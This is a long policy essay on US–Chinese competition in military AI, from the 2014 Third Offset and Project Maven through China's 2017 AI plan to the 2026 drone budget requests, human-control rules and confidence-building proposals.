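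The system could also start a war in response to a false alarm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, American leaders decided to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets shot one down, the Americans changed their minds, but a machine with the original instruction would have attacked.

Human supervision does not guarantee better decisions. In 2003, highly automated American Patriot air defences hit friendly forces in two incidents while people were supervising them. The supervisors trusted the machine too much, and hurried human approval of a machine's decisions adds delay but prevents few errors. The incidents also show that missile defence, where the need for speed makes the strongest case for automation, works safely only if the system can recognise its own side's aircraft.

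A country also cannot easily see whether its rival has removed human approval. The argument for removing its own then rests on what the rival may have done, which is worst-case planning again. One alternative is to build forces that can survive a fast first strike, so that nobody has to decide in seconds. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country might do well to insist that its adversary keep people in control, since a rival's officers may be less dangerous than its unsupervised machines.

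### What could reduce the doubt

Meserole thought governments could make rivals less uncertain by testing weapons publicly, and gave as an example a Chinese naval trial of more than 50 drones in June 2018. A test shows what a country is working on, but its organisers choose the weather, the targets and any opponent, so it may greatly overstate how the weapon would perform in war. The uncrewed aircraft in Beijing's 2025 parade revealed even less about their software. Governments may also hide their best systems, so displays don't give a reliable upper limit on what a country can do.

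Confidence-building measures require less of governments than arms control does. CNAS (2021), Scharre's institute, defines them as steps to build trust and prevent accidental war, usually through transparency, notification and monitoring. Kahl proposed that the United States and China tell each other about exercises with drone swarms and share safety lessons afterwards. He also wanted them to exchange their testing principles and procedures, but not the code. Each country could then see whether its rival tests its weapons seriously, without learning how those weapons find targets.

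Kahl also proposed that both countries require a person's explicit permission for any use of weapons in routine encounters, such as one aircraft intercepting another. The two militaries already have rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which they reviewed in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). A pledge on human permission would fit into those rules. Nobody could verify it by inspection, but it would apply to the peacetime encounters in which automatic fire makes the least sense.

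Governments could also limit the hardware they can see. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, notes that efforts to detect misuse of AI have concentrated on hardware because software spreads easily and escapes monitoring. A limit on the number of drones would be fairly easy to check, but their owners could still improve the software, much as the 1972 limit on missile launchers still allowed countries to add warheads.

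Chips are a more promising target for inspection where training a model takes thousands of them. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) concluded that the foreseeable problems of verification could be made no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. That would require affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that governments could expand quickly once they had the political will. Neither condition is easy to meet, and the approach suits large models better than a drone whose software runs on a small computer.

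### Proposals in 2026 and the US–Chinese dialogue

Fujimoto and Benz, of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, want AI researchers to help create the tools that inspectors lack. One of their ideas is to monitor how much computing power goes into military AI. They suspect that computing power is a better guide to danger in military systems than in AI generally, and they call for experiments to test this hypothesis. If small models turn out to be dangerous enough, monitoring large ones will miss much of the threat. They also concede that it may be too early for arms control in AI.

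*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check whether countries are obeying limits on research that advances the most capable general-purpose models. It deliberately leaves open exactly which research an agreement should ban, though it considers banning research that would weaken verification, such as methods for training one model across many scattered sites. Inspecting an autonomous drone would require different tools.

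American and Chinese experts have discussed military AI since October 2019 in talks run by the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, and Tsinghua University. They had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). One difficulty is deciding which dangers to address first. Sisson, a Brookings participant, observed that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability of a military crisis caused by AI. She suggested ranking dangers by the number of ways they could arise, or by how soon the technology will be ready. Sun warned that ranking by readiness could miss an immature technology that advances suddenly, which is also what worst-case planners typically worry about.

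In September 2026 Sisson and Jiang published proposals for preventing accidents from being mistaken for attacks. Jiang wanted a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", because two governments can use the phrase for very different amounts of autonomy. Qi Haotian of Peking University, writing in the Tsinghua collection, thought each side should use such a channel only to report quickly when an incident occurred, which systems it affected, how sure officials were about its cause, whether the signals might be fake, and what they had done to contain it. Arguments about blame would wait until later.

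Neither government had publicly endorsed the Sisson and Jiang proposals when The Straits Times reported them. Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on a dialogue about what the American side called "super intelligence" and on a channel for reporting incidents. The agreement includes no way to verify or enforce it, as War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out. In February, both countries had declined to sign a declaration on military AI that 35 other states signed at a summit in Spain, according to RealClearWire's *The Summit Trump Should Schedule After Beijing* (2026).

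A hotline also helps only if the other side answers in time. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explained that Chinese officers will not respond until the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. The experts who proposed the AI hotline worried about incidents that leave a government only minutes to decide whether it is under attack.

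## The American offset strategy and China's plan for AI warfare, 2014 to 2022

Late in 2014 the US defense secretary, Chuck Hagel, announced a "Third Offset Strategy" to keep American forces ahead of China and Russia. Over the next year Pentagon officials built it around AI and machines that work alongside soldiers. Chinese military authors studied the strategy closely, and in July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. American worries about China's progress then strengthened calls in Washington for a national AI strategy. The two governments appear to have been reacting to each other, though each also had reasons that had little to do with the other.

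### The missile problem

American forces expect to fight far from home. To defend Taiwan, for example, they would have to send ships and aircraft across the Pacific and into range of Chinese missiles and the sensors that guide them. American planners call this problem anti-access and area denial, because the missiles can keep forces out of a region and attack those that get in.

Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense and the Third Offset's main advocate, said in a December 2015 speech that at least two large states were spending heavily to match American guided weapons (*Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work*). He said American forces might have to break into a region against salvos as dense, accurate and long-ranged as their own, and then fight an equally advanced enemy, all under cyber and electronic attack.

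Work said he was planning against rivals' "capabilities, not necessarily intentions". He had good evidence about missiles. Russia was firing long-range conventional missiles in Syria as he spoke, and China's missile force was holding massive exercises. Ukrainian commanders had reported being hit by artillery within minutes of using a radio.

Work had much less evidence about AI. He said China was investing heavily in robotics and quoted General Gerasimov, the head of the Russian general staff, who expected robotic units that could fight independently. Members of a Pentagon advisory board believed AI had reached a turning point, but Work admitted they could not prove it. Gerasimov's forecast was premature at best. When Russia later tested an uncrewed armed vehicle in Syria, the vehicle lost its signal and missed its targets, according to The Indian Express' *Mutually automated destruction*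 (2026).

An "offset" makes up for a rival's numbers with better technology. In the 1950s the United States relied on battlefield nuclear weapons to offset larger Soviet armies, and from the 1970s it developed precision-guided weapons for the same purpose. It demonstrated this second offset in the 1991 Gulf War. The US Department of Defense (2015) told Congress that no nation had followed that war more closely than China. The Third Offset was therefore partly a response to what China had learned from the second.

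### Machines to help people fight

Work's plan had five parts: systems that learn from data, software that helps people decide, equipment such as wearable displays, teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and weapons that could keep working under cyber and electronic attack. He argued that a person and a machine together could beat either alone. A computer had beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in 2005 two amateurs with three personal computers defeated both grandmasters and machines.

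He also described how such a network might attack a group of ships. The Americans fire seven missiles, and one of them flies high to watch the defences. It reports anything new to a learning system, which recommends a change. A commander adjusts the plan, and the next seven missiles fly with altered software. Work acknowledged that many people in the Pentagon doubted that anyone could perfect or protect such a network.

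He believed that only people should decide when to use lethal force, but he made an exception for defence against attacks too fast for people to respond to. He also predicted that authoritarian governments would prefer full automation because they distrust their own people. His main evidence was that the Soviets had planned to automate their own system for finding and striking targets.

Work said in Breaking Defense's *We'll Unveil Third Offset Details In FY17 Budget, Except The Black Part* (2015) that there were too many "fast followers" for the advantage to last 40 years. He wanted an advantage that would last five to ten years, and he wanted to start developing the next one immediately. This meant paying for protection repeatedly, a cost that the simple insurance calculation for worst-case planning leaves out.

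### The black curtain

Work told his audience to expect $12 billion to $15 billion in the 2017 budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations to test his five ideas. According to Inside Defense, the request for the Third Offset was $3.6 billion for 2017 and $18 billion over five years, so Work's figure may have covered several years.

Conn (2017), in *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, still used the larger figure, writing that the Pentagon had requested $12 billion to $15 billion for "AI and autonomous weaponry". Anyone who relied on that account would have thought the 2017 programme was three to four times its actual size and taken a budget for experiments to be a budget for weapons.

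Work said that the Pentagon would "reveal to deter and conceal for warfighting advantage", and that he wanted competitors to wonder what was behind "the black curtain". More than $6 billion of the five-year request was classified. But in February 2016 the defense secretary, Ash Carter, revealed that a fighter jet flying at nine-tenths of the speed of sound had launched a swarm of small autonomous drones. He said that the office behind them would "confound potential opponents", Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

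This approach had a precedent. In 1977, by Work's account, the Americans demonstrated Assault Breaker, a system for finding and striking Soviet tank formations. The Soviets then held a large exercise based on what they thought the Americans could do, and the results alarmed them. Within five years the head of their general staff had concluded that conventional guided weapons could stop a Soviet offensive as effectively as small nuclear weapons could.

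American secrecy about new weapons could discourage an attack only if rivals believed it hid something powerful, but that belief also gave them a reason to arm. Chinese planners could estimate what was most likely from what the Americans had tested and how long their weapons usually took to build, but to plan for the worst case they had to assume that the secret programmes worked. The Pentagon had not discussed stealth aircraft publicly until 1989, so they could not rule out another surprise.

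In fact, the Pentagon had decided very little. In November 2015 Work said he could not yet explain exactly what the Third Offset was. The following February he told Breaking Defense (2016) that the Pentagon needed another year of thought before making "any firm bets". Khrushchev had also encouraged a rival to imagine weapons he did not have, and the Americans built a very large missile force. Work was more open, describing his programme as a set of tests, but this would do little to reassure a planner who assumed the tests would succeed.

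Work accepted that others would follow, saying he did not mind if people were "chasing our exhaust" as long as the United States led. He assumed the United States could stay ahead of a Chinese response, though his own forecast of a five-to-ten-year advantage shows how hard that would be.

### Project Maven

By 2017 American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and the Pentagon began its best-known early AI project in response. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Algorithmic Warfare Cell Gets Its First Mission* (2017), analysts spent 80% of their time on routine tasks and usually typed what they saw into a spreadsheet.

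On 26 April 2017 Work signed the US Department of Defense memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)*, which set up the team. The memo opens with the need to keep an advantage over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors". But the team's first task was to help analyse drone video for the campaign against Islamic State (ISIS), which had no comparable AI programme.

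Project Maven's software was to pick out 38 classes of objects in video. Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the US Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*. If routine tasks took 80% of an analyst's time, the software would have to take over five-eighths of that work to double the analyst's output, and five-sixths to triple it. Cukor also said that "we are in an AI arms race", but he was referring to competition among the big internet companies, not with China.

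The team's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, later recalled that it needed those companies because the military's own laboratories would have taken at least a couple of years to produce results. Google helped build the software, but its employees protested that the company should not help identify targets for drone strikes. Google eventually withdrew, and the data-analysis firm Palantir took over in 2019.

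The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported that Maven started with six people and that its software was in use against ISIS within months. This was extremely fast for a military project. It weakens the usual argument for hedging, because a government that can field useful software in months has less reason to buy it years ahead, though it may still need to collect data and hire engineers early.

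Maven therefore met an existing need, since the Pentagon would have had more video than it could review even if China had no AI industry. But software that can find ISIS trucks could probably be retrained to find Chinese military trucks, and Work called in his memo for similar technology in other areas of military intelligence. Chinese planners thus had some reason to take the memo's opening sentence about competitors seriously.

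### The Chinese plan of 2017

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan in July 2017, three months after Work's memo. The plan called for China to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025, and be the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also called for the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion in 2030.

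The plan in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) is mostly about the economy and public services, including farms, orchards, courts, hospitals and care for the elderly. Its short section on military use covers cooperation between military and civilian researchers, and calls for AI to support command decisions, defence equipment and "military deduction", a literal translation of a term for wargaming and simulation. The plan also mentions military use several times elsewhere.

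The plan also said that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and protect their security, and were trying to "seize the initiative". It acknowledged that China lagged in basic theory, algorithms and advanced chips, and lacked talented researchers. The plan expressed both fear of falling behind and hope that AI would restore economic growth, but it gave far more space to the hope.

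China's large technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets, according to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018). In 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan to create "new momentum for economic development" (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University).

### "Intelligentised" warfare

Chinese officers divide modern warfare into stages. Mechanised armies depend on engines and armour, and "informatised" ones on networks and precise information. In the next stage, "intelligentised" warfare, AI would help with everything from logistics to command. In October 2017, President Xi Jinping told the armed forces to speed up the shift to this stage.

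In July 2019 China's State Council Information Office published *China's National Defense in the New Era*, a white paper that presents Chinese defence policy as defensive. It says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", a phrase that Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, singled out as a sign of new thinking. The phrase describes a trend and does not commit China to any particular weapon. China's armed forces had adopted neither a formal definition of intelligentised warfare nor a plan for it when CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* reviewed the writings of Chinese theorists.

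Those theorists wrote a great deal about the United States. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles, published between 1988 and 2022, whose titles contain both "intelligent" and "military". Ninety of them mentioned the United States, and the word for it appeared more often than the names of all other countries combined. Very few such articles appeared before 2015. The number rose sharply after the announcement of the Third Offset and the victories of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go.

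Many of the Chinese writers feared being left behind. Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group, wrote in 2017 that the Americans had announced the Third Offset to widen their lead, and that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng, of China's National Defence University, warned that a country falling behind in AI might never recover, because "war may not give you time to catch up".

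Wang's employer, a defence company that tests drone swarms, stood to gain from the urgency he recommended, as Vickers did from the British naval scare. Articles chosen for their titles also tend to come from people who already think military AI is important. A few writers disagreed, including Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned in 2022 that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

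### Reaction and older aims

The timing suggests that American actions influenced China, but the Third Offset and AlphaGo came too close together to tell from the number of articles which mattered more. AlphaGo was a civilian program, so Chinese officers who learned from it were responding to a technical advance rather than a rival's weapon, and they might have drawn the same lesson if a Chinese or French laboratory had built it.

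Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, wrote in a paper for the Hoover Institution that the Third Offset had shaped China's military priorities, but that China's AI research went back to a state programme of the late 1980s.

| Chinese activity | Signs of a reaction | Earlier or separate causes |
|---|---|---|
| Military writing on AI | It grew rapidly after the Third Offset and AlphaGo | The first article in the study appeared in 1988 |
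| The 2017 national plan | It closely resembles two White House papers of 2016 | Company investment and an earlier economic plan |
| Intelligentised warfare | Officers studied the Third Offset closely | Decades of military modernisation |
| AI for electronic warfare | Officers worried about American work in the same field | The need to protect communications from jamming |
| Drone swarms | A museum display shows one attacking an aircraft carrier | A long-standing preference for cheap ways to threaten a stronger force |

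Some entries in the right-hand column are weaker than they look. The 1988 article urged China to hurry because of American progress. China's 2015 white paper described a trend towards "intelligent, stealthy and unmanned" weapons, as the Jamestown Foundation notes, but Hagel had already announced the Third Offset.

Electronic warfare is the clearest case of one programme prompting another. Robert Work had described American research into aircraft that could recognise an unfamiliar enemy signal and respond during the same mission. Elsa Kania wrote that concern about American efforts partly explained China's interest in the same technology. China's response to the Third Offset as a whole was much less closely tied to particular American programmes. It also included imitation, as Chinese officers treated the United States as a model as well as a threat and borrowed some of its vocabulary.

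According to Kania (2021), the Chinese military also regarded AI as a "unique opportunity" to gain an operational advantage. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the military's science and technology commission, called it a rare chance to leap ahead. A planner who thinks this way would pursue AI even if he were sure that his rival had stopped. China would probably have developed military AI without the Third Offset, but the American strategy seems to have made the work more urgent.

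### The American response and the forecasts

According to Kania, American concern about China helped produce the American AI Initiative, which the White House launched in February 2019. The Pentagon issued an AI strategy, dated 2018, and established a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which delivered its final report in 2021. War on the Rocks grouped these steps with calls for the United States to form an alliance against Chinese AI development.

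The Chinese planners had copied much from Washington. Many Americans nonetheless assumed that Beijing could simply carry out its plan, and some wanted the United States to organise its whole society in response. *The US Factor* links the American belief in a Chinese lead to the Biden administration's limits on sales of advanced chips to China. By then, writers in both countries believed that their own side was behind or soon would be, and were citing the other's progress as a reason to do more.

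Paul Scharre argued in *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019) that falling behind in AI was a smaller risk than countries all rushing to deploy unsafe systems because they believed they were in a race.

The strongest American forecasts have not come true so far. In 2021 the Pentagon's former software chief said that China had already won the AI battle. That year Eric Schmidt, who chaired the National Security Commission, and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article titled "China Will Soon Lead the U.S. in Tech". In 2026 Scharre's institute, CNAS, wrote that the United States was still widely seen as ahead at the frontier of AI. China has until 2030 to meet its own target.

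Work's forecast of fast followers has held up better. The Indian Express reported that after China displayed new combat drones in September 2025, Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme was behind. That was just under ten years after Work predicted an advantage of five to ten years. The officials were judging a parade, which reveals little about software, and it remains unclear which country leads in military AI overall. If they were right about the drones, Hu was wrong, in at least one important area, to fear that a country that fell behind could never catch up.

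There is less evidence for Work's prediction that authoritarian governments would automate everything. By 2026 two unnamed American officials had said that China and Russia were experimenting with letting AI make battlefield decisions on its own. But the Chinese writings that Kania reviewed before 2020 mostly described AI as an aid to commanders, much as Work had in his speech.

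## Autonomous combat drones, 2023 to 2026

In August 2023 the US deputy secretary of defense, Kathleen Hicks, announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years. In September 2025 China paraded drones built to fly beside fighter jets, and Pentagon officials concluded that their programme was behind. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress to raise the budget of the office that had absorbed Replicator from about $226 million to almost $55 billion. The two countries were partly reacting to each other, but most of the requested money was for smaller and cheaper drones than the ones on parade, and officials justified it mainly by pointing to wars already under way.

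### Replicator and the war over Taiwan

Robert Work's Third Offset aimed to overcome a rival's larger numbers with better technology. Kathleen Hicks wanted large numbers as well as better technology. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, quoted her call for platforms that were "small, smart, cheap, and many" and reported that the aim was to keep pace with China.

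The Pentagon wanted the drones particularly for the Pacific, where its planners most feared a Chinese attack on Taiwan. American ships and aircraft would have to come within range of Chinese missiles, as Work had warned, and the United States could not quickly replace any it lost. Cheap drones are expendable, and a commander can send more of them than the defenders have interceptors. American planners meant to do the same with multiple warheads in the 1960s.

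The evidence for this threat was fairly good, because analysts can count warships and missile launchers in satellite images. Replicator did not depend on any estimate of Chinese AI, but it did depend on American AI, in which the Pentagon had less reason for confidence. Bajak reported that the Pentagon had more than 800 unclassified AI projects, many still in testing. Gregory Allen, a former Pentagon AI official, said the department was struggling to adopt the results of the last breakthrough in machine learning. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, said the AI in use mostly helped people and that none of it was "running around on its own".

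Hicks's two-year deadline passed in August 2025. In October 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he wanted to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Hegseth was describing the whole department, yet its purchases were still in the thousands, the scale Hicks had promised for a year earlier, so Replicator seems to have changed the scale of American drone buying less than she had hoped. A month later the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained about the "lagging pace" at which the Pentagon bought new technology.

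In December 2025 the Pentagon launched a second plan for cheap drones, Drone Dominance, to buy about 340,000 small drones over two years for $1 billion, or roughly $2,900 each. At that price, an army can treat drones as ammunition. The Army expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027.

### The parade in Beijing and the factory in Ohio

President Xi Jinping watched the September 2025 parade with his guests Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un. *US, China race to build AI weapons*, an April 2026 New York Times report by Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian that The Indian Express printed at greater length, describes the American response. Three American defence and intelligence officials told the reporters that the Pentagon had concluded after the parade that its programme for uncrewed combat aircraft lagged China's. Officials then pressed American companies to speed up.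 In March 2026 Anduril, a Californian defence start-up, began making its Fury, a self-flying combat aircraft that looked similar to the Chinese ones, at its factory outside Columbus, Ohio. Production started three months ahead of schedule, which one defence official called part of an effort to close the gap.

The Chinese parade may have brought Anduril's production forward by three months, but it did not create the programme. Production began six months after the parade and had originally been scheduled for June, nine months after it. Hardly anyone can design a combat aircraft and set up a factory for it in nine months, so Anduril must have been well advanced with both before the parade.

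Anduril also stood to gain from the alarm. Its founder, Palmer Luckey, told the reporters that Russia, China and the United States were all building AI weapons as a deterrent and for "mutually assured destruction". The comparison with nuclear weapons is loose, because nuclear deterrence depends on the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack, and nobody has shown that a drone force could survive a surprise attack and then destroy a whole society. In September 2026 Hegseth named Luckey as one of three leaders of Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of which weapons future wars will require. The appointment gives an arms maker a more formal role in judging the threat than Vickers had in 1909.

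A parade shows an aircraft's shape but little about its software, and even a flying display can make drones seem more capable than they have been proven to be. According to The Indian Express, a Chinese supplier flew 67 drones in unison at a 2016 air show in Zhuhai, and an animated film then showed them destroying a missile launcher. The flight was good evidence that the company could coordinate 67 drones in calm conditions, but the attack was shown only in the film.

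Parades can be accurate. The Galosh missile that the Soviet Union showed in 1964 really was an interceptor, although the Soviets built only half as many as they had planned. A parade is reasonable evidence of what a government is trying to build, but weaker evidence of how many it will have or how well they will work. The American officials may also have had secret information. But seven months after the parade, Frenkel and colleagues could still say publicly only that it was unclear which country was furthest ahead, because many programmes were in development and budgets were classified.

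The same officials thought Russia was ahead in building facilities that could make advanced drones. That judgement is easier to trust, because factories are large and stay in one place, which makes them easier to observe.

Despite American fear of the Chinese aircraft, the House Armed Services Committee voted in June 2026 to cut nearly $137 million from research on the Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the Air Force's programme for uncrewed aircraft that accompany fighters, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. The cut suggests that the committee did not believe China held a dangerous lead in this type of aircraft.

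Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, told Frenkel and colleagues that countries should develop military AI with "a prudent and responsible attitude", and pointed to Chinese proposals for international rules on it. This diplomatic statement gives little idea of how Chinese officers judged the Fury. When Bajak wrote in 2023, China had not signed the American-sponsored pledge on responsible military use of AI, and neither had Russia, Iran, India or Pakistan.

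### A request for $54.6 billion

The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) works directly with companies to test their drones and the software that coordinates them. It received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times as much, according to officials in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The increase appeared to be the largest in one year for any defence programme or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

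Only $1 billion of this was in the regular budget. The Pentagon hoped to get the other $53.6 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass certain spending bills by a simple majority. The Department of War's *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) sets out how the Pentagon would divide the money.

| Part of the $53.6 billion | Billions of dollars | Share | What it would pay for |
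|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases and "industrial demand signal" | 16.85 | 31% | Uncrewed systems for air, land and sea |
| Defence against drones | 14.40 | 27% | Interceptors and protection for more than 250 sites |
| Logistics under attack | 13.53 | 25% | Leased sites, containers and commercial transport |
| Collaborative autonomy | 4.50 | 8% | Software and controls that let drones work together |
| Force generation | 4.32 | 8% | Staff, training and exercises |

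The Pentagon justified the request by citing "lessons learned from recent conflicts" and the need to buy small aerial drones in bulk, including one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) separately lists another $20.6 billion for other autonomous and remotely operated systems, including aircraft like those in the Beijing parade, such as the Collaborative Combat Aircraft. Press reports of $70 billion or more for drones combine the two sums.

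Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, gave three reasons for using reconciliation: it would give the Pentagon more freedom over when to spend the money, the Pentagon wanted a one-time increase, and drone technology was changing quickly. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who oversees the planning of forces and resources, said the Pentagon did not mean to choose one design and "procure it forever". These reasons explain why the Pentagon wanted flexible money, but not why it wanted as much as $54 billion.

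Part of the explanation may be that the total budget was set before the details. In January 2026, three months before the detailed request, President Trump announced that the 2027 military budget should be $1.5 trillion instead of $1 trillion. Officials then had another half a trillion dollars to allocate, and drones were an obvious choice. A planner who works from a threat, even the worst plausible one, starts by estimating how many drones the enemy might have. The published documents include no such estimate, although the Pentagon refers readers with security clearances to further details.

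More than a quarter of the money would protect American sites from drones. This part is the easiest to justify, because cheap attack drones exist in large numbers, armies use them every day, and a gun or interceptor beside an American base threatens nobody in China. Such a weapon comes close to Jervis's ideal of one that is visibly defensive. A Chinese planner would examine the purchases and the logistics more closely, because a network that can keep drones supplied across the Pacific would help to defend Taiwan and could also support an attack on Chinese ships and bases.

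### What Congress did

Congress had approved little of the request by late November 2026, and it still had to settle the final figure.

| | Money for DAWG |
|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 budget | $225.9 million |
| Pentagon request for 2027 | $54.6 billion |
| House Appropriations Committee, June | $1 billion |
| Senate Appropriations Committee, November | An additional $3 billion |

The House committee called it "risky and uncoordinated" to pay for major purchases through a separate bill (MeriTalk, *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). Trump and Hegseth tried again after the November elections, before Democrats took majority control. Hegseth wanted at least $350 billion in reconciliation money for the whole Pentagon (Rainey, 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*). Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, replied that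 a bill of that size was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, 2026, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*).

The senators' $3 billion figure appears in *Defense, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft bill. If that money comes on top of the $1 billion in the regular request, DAWG would get $4 billion, which is only 7% of what the Pentagon asked for but nearly 18 times the 2026 budget. The committee did not dispute the need for drones, but argued that a single large payment would not persuade companies to build factories, because they invest when they expect orders every year. It added that almost a year after Congress passed an earlier reconciliation package, the Pentagon had committed only half of it to contracts.

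Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in October that if Congress refused the money, the Pentagon would consider giving up some of its costlier conventional weapons to keep buying drones. Giving up a ship or an aircraft to pay for drones would be much stronger evidence of how much the Pentagon's leaders value them than a request for extra money.

Chinese planners can read all of this. Those who go by the likely outcome will expect DAWG to have a few billion dollars, while those who plan for the worst will start from the $54.6 billion, nearly fourteen times as much, and add whatever they suspect is in the secret annexes. Conn made a similar mistake about the Third Offset in 2017, treating a figure far above the actual request as the budget. A government that announces an enormous programme but funds only a small part of it can therefore alarm its rival without gaining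 the drones.

### Doubts about readiness

Critics of the request mostly accepted that drones matter but doubted that the armed forces could use so many. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, summarising a Guardian report, said that David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, called the request the largest financial commitment to autonomous warfare in history. He warned that the United States had no doctrine for using formations of autonomous drones, and that its commanders would need extensive training to direct them. The table above gives some support to his worry, since the Pentagon planned to spend almost four times as much on buying systems as on the people and exercises needed to operate them.

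Olaf Hichwa, a co-founder of the American drone maker Neros, welcomed the money but said that the Pentagon sometimes buys what looks good in a demonstration. A swarm flying over a base impresses visiting generals, and he hoped DAWG would learn to tell such displays from autonomy that works in battle. If American officers can misjudge a swarm that their own suppliers show them at close range, they may also misjudge aircraft in a Beijing parade.

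Kristofer Harrison, a former Russia specialist at the State Department, thought the fund would mainly benefit Anduril. He wanted the United States to work with Ukrainian manufacturers, who make cheaper drones in larger numbers and test them in combat every day. Hichwa sells a competing product and Harrison had a policy to promote, but both pointed out that nobody had tried the expensive American systems against an enemy trying to defeat them.

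### Pressure on Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and was updated in 2023. It does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. Senior officials must also formally review certain autonomous weapons before the armed forces field them. When Bajak asked in 2023 whether any review was under way, a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but experts told him that faster computing and drones fighting in swarms would reduce people to supervisors.

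In May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, who chaired a Senate hearing on military technology, asked whether the policy could keep up with DAWG. She said the Pentagon was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace not foreseen when the directive was written. Michael replied, according to The Cipher Brief, that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of what adversaries might do and what the Pentagon had learned in Iran. He expected it to change more often from then on.

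His examples were autonomous mine-hunting in the Strait of Hormuz and interceptors that would have about 90 seconds to hit a missile after launch. Both are reasonable candidates for automation, but the case for either would be just as strong if China had no autonomous drones.

"What's possible by the adversary" is a much broader reason, because almost any degree of autonomy is possible for an adversary with capable engineers, and outsiders cannot easily tell which degree it has chosen. If American officials relax the rules to match what China might be doing, they will never find evidence that they should stop.

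The public directive is also one of the few things a rival can observe about autonomy in American weapons. China cannot verify that the Pentagon obeys it, but officers, lawyers and companies who disregard a published rule run some risk of exposure. If the Pentagon loosens the directive, Chinese planners will have public evidence that the Americans are giving weapons more autonomy. The Americans have no comparable evidence about China, although two unnamed officials have said that it is experimenting.

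### How Ukraine and Russia adapt

Soldiers in Ukraine learn in combat what the other side's drones can do. Russia invaded in 2022 with more guns, money and men than Ukraine had. Ukrainians turned hobbyists' racing drones into weapons that eventually became more lethal than artillery, and they used remote-controlled boats to pin down Russia's Black Sea fleet, as The Indian Express recounts.

Each successful weapon gives the other side a reason to find a countermeasure. A pilot flies a small drone through a radio link, so the defender jams the link. The attacker can switch frequencies, but the defender can jam those too. The attacker can also add software that keeps the drone on its target after the link fails, which is one reason autonomy has spread in this war. Russia's Lancet attack drone, for example, originally relied on human pilots but has since gained autonomous targeting. Engineers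 on each side can take apart wrecked drones, and operators know within weeks whether a change has improved their results.

Long-range plans poorly predicted these developments. In 2014 Russian military planners set a goal of making 30% of their country's combat power autonomous by 2025, and a foreign analyst who treated that goal as a forecast would have prepared for the wrong machines. Russia's uncrewed armed vehicle failed in Syria, and its best-known progress during the war came from improving a drone that people already flew.

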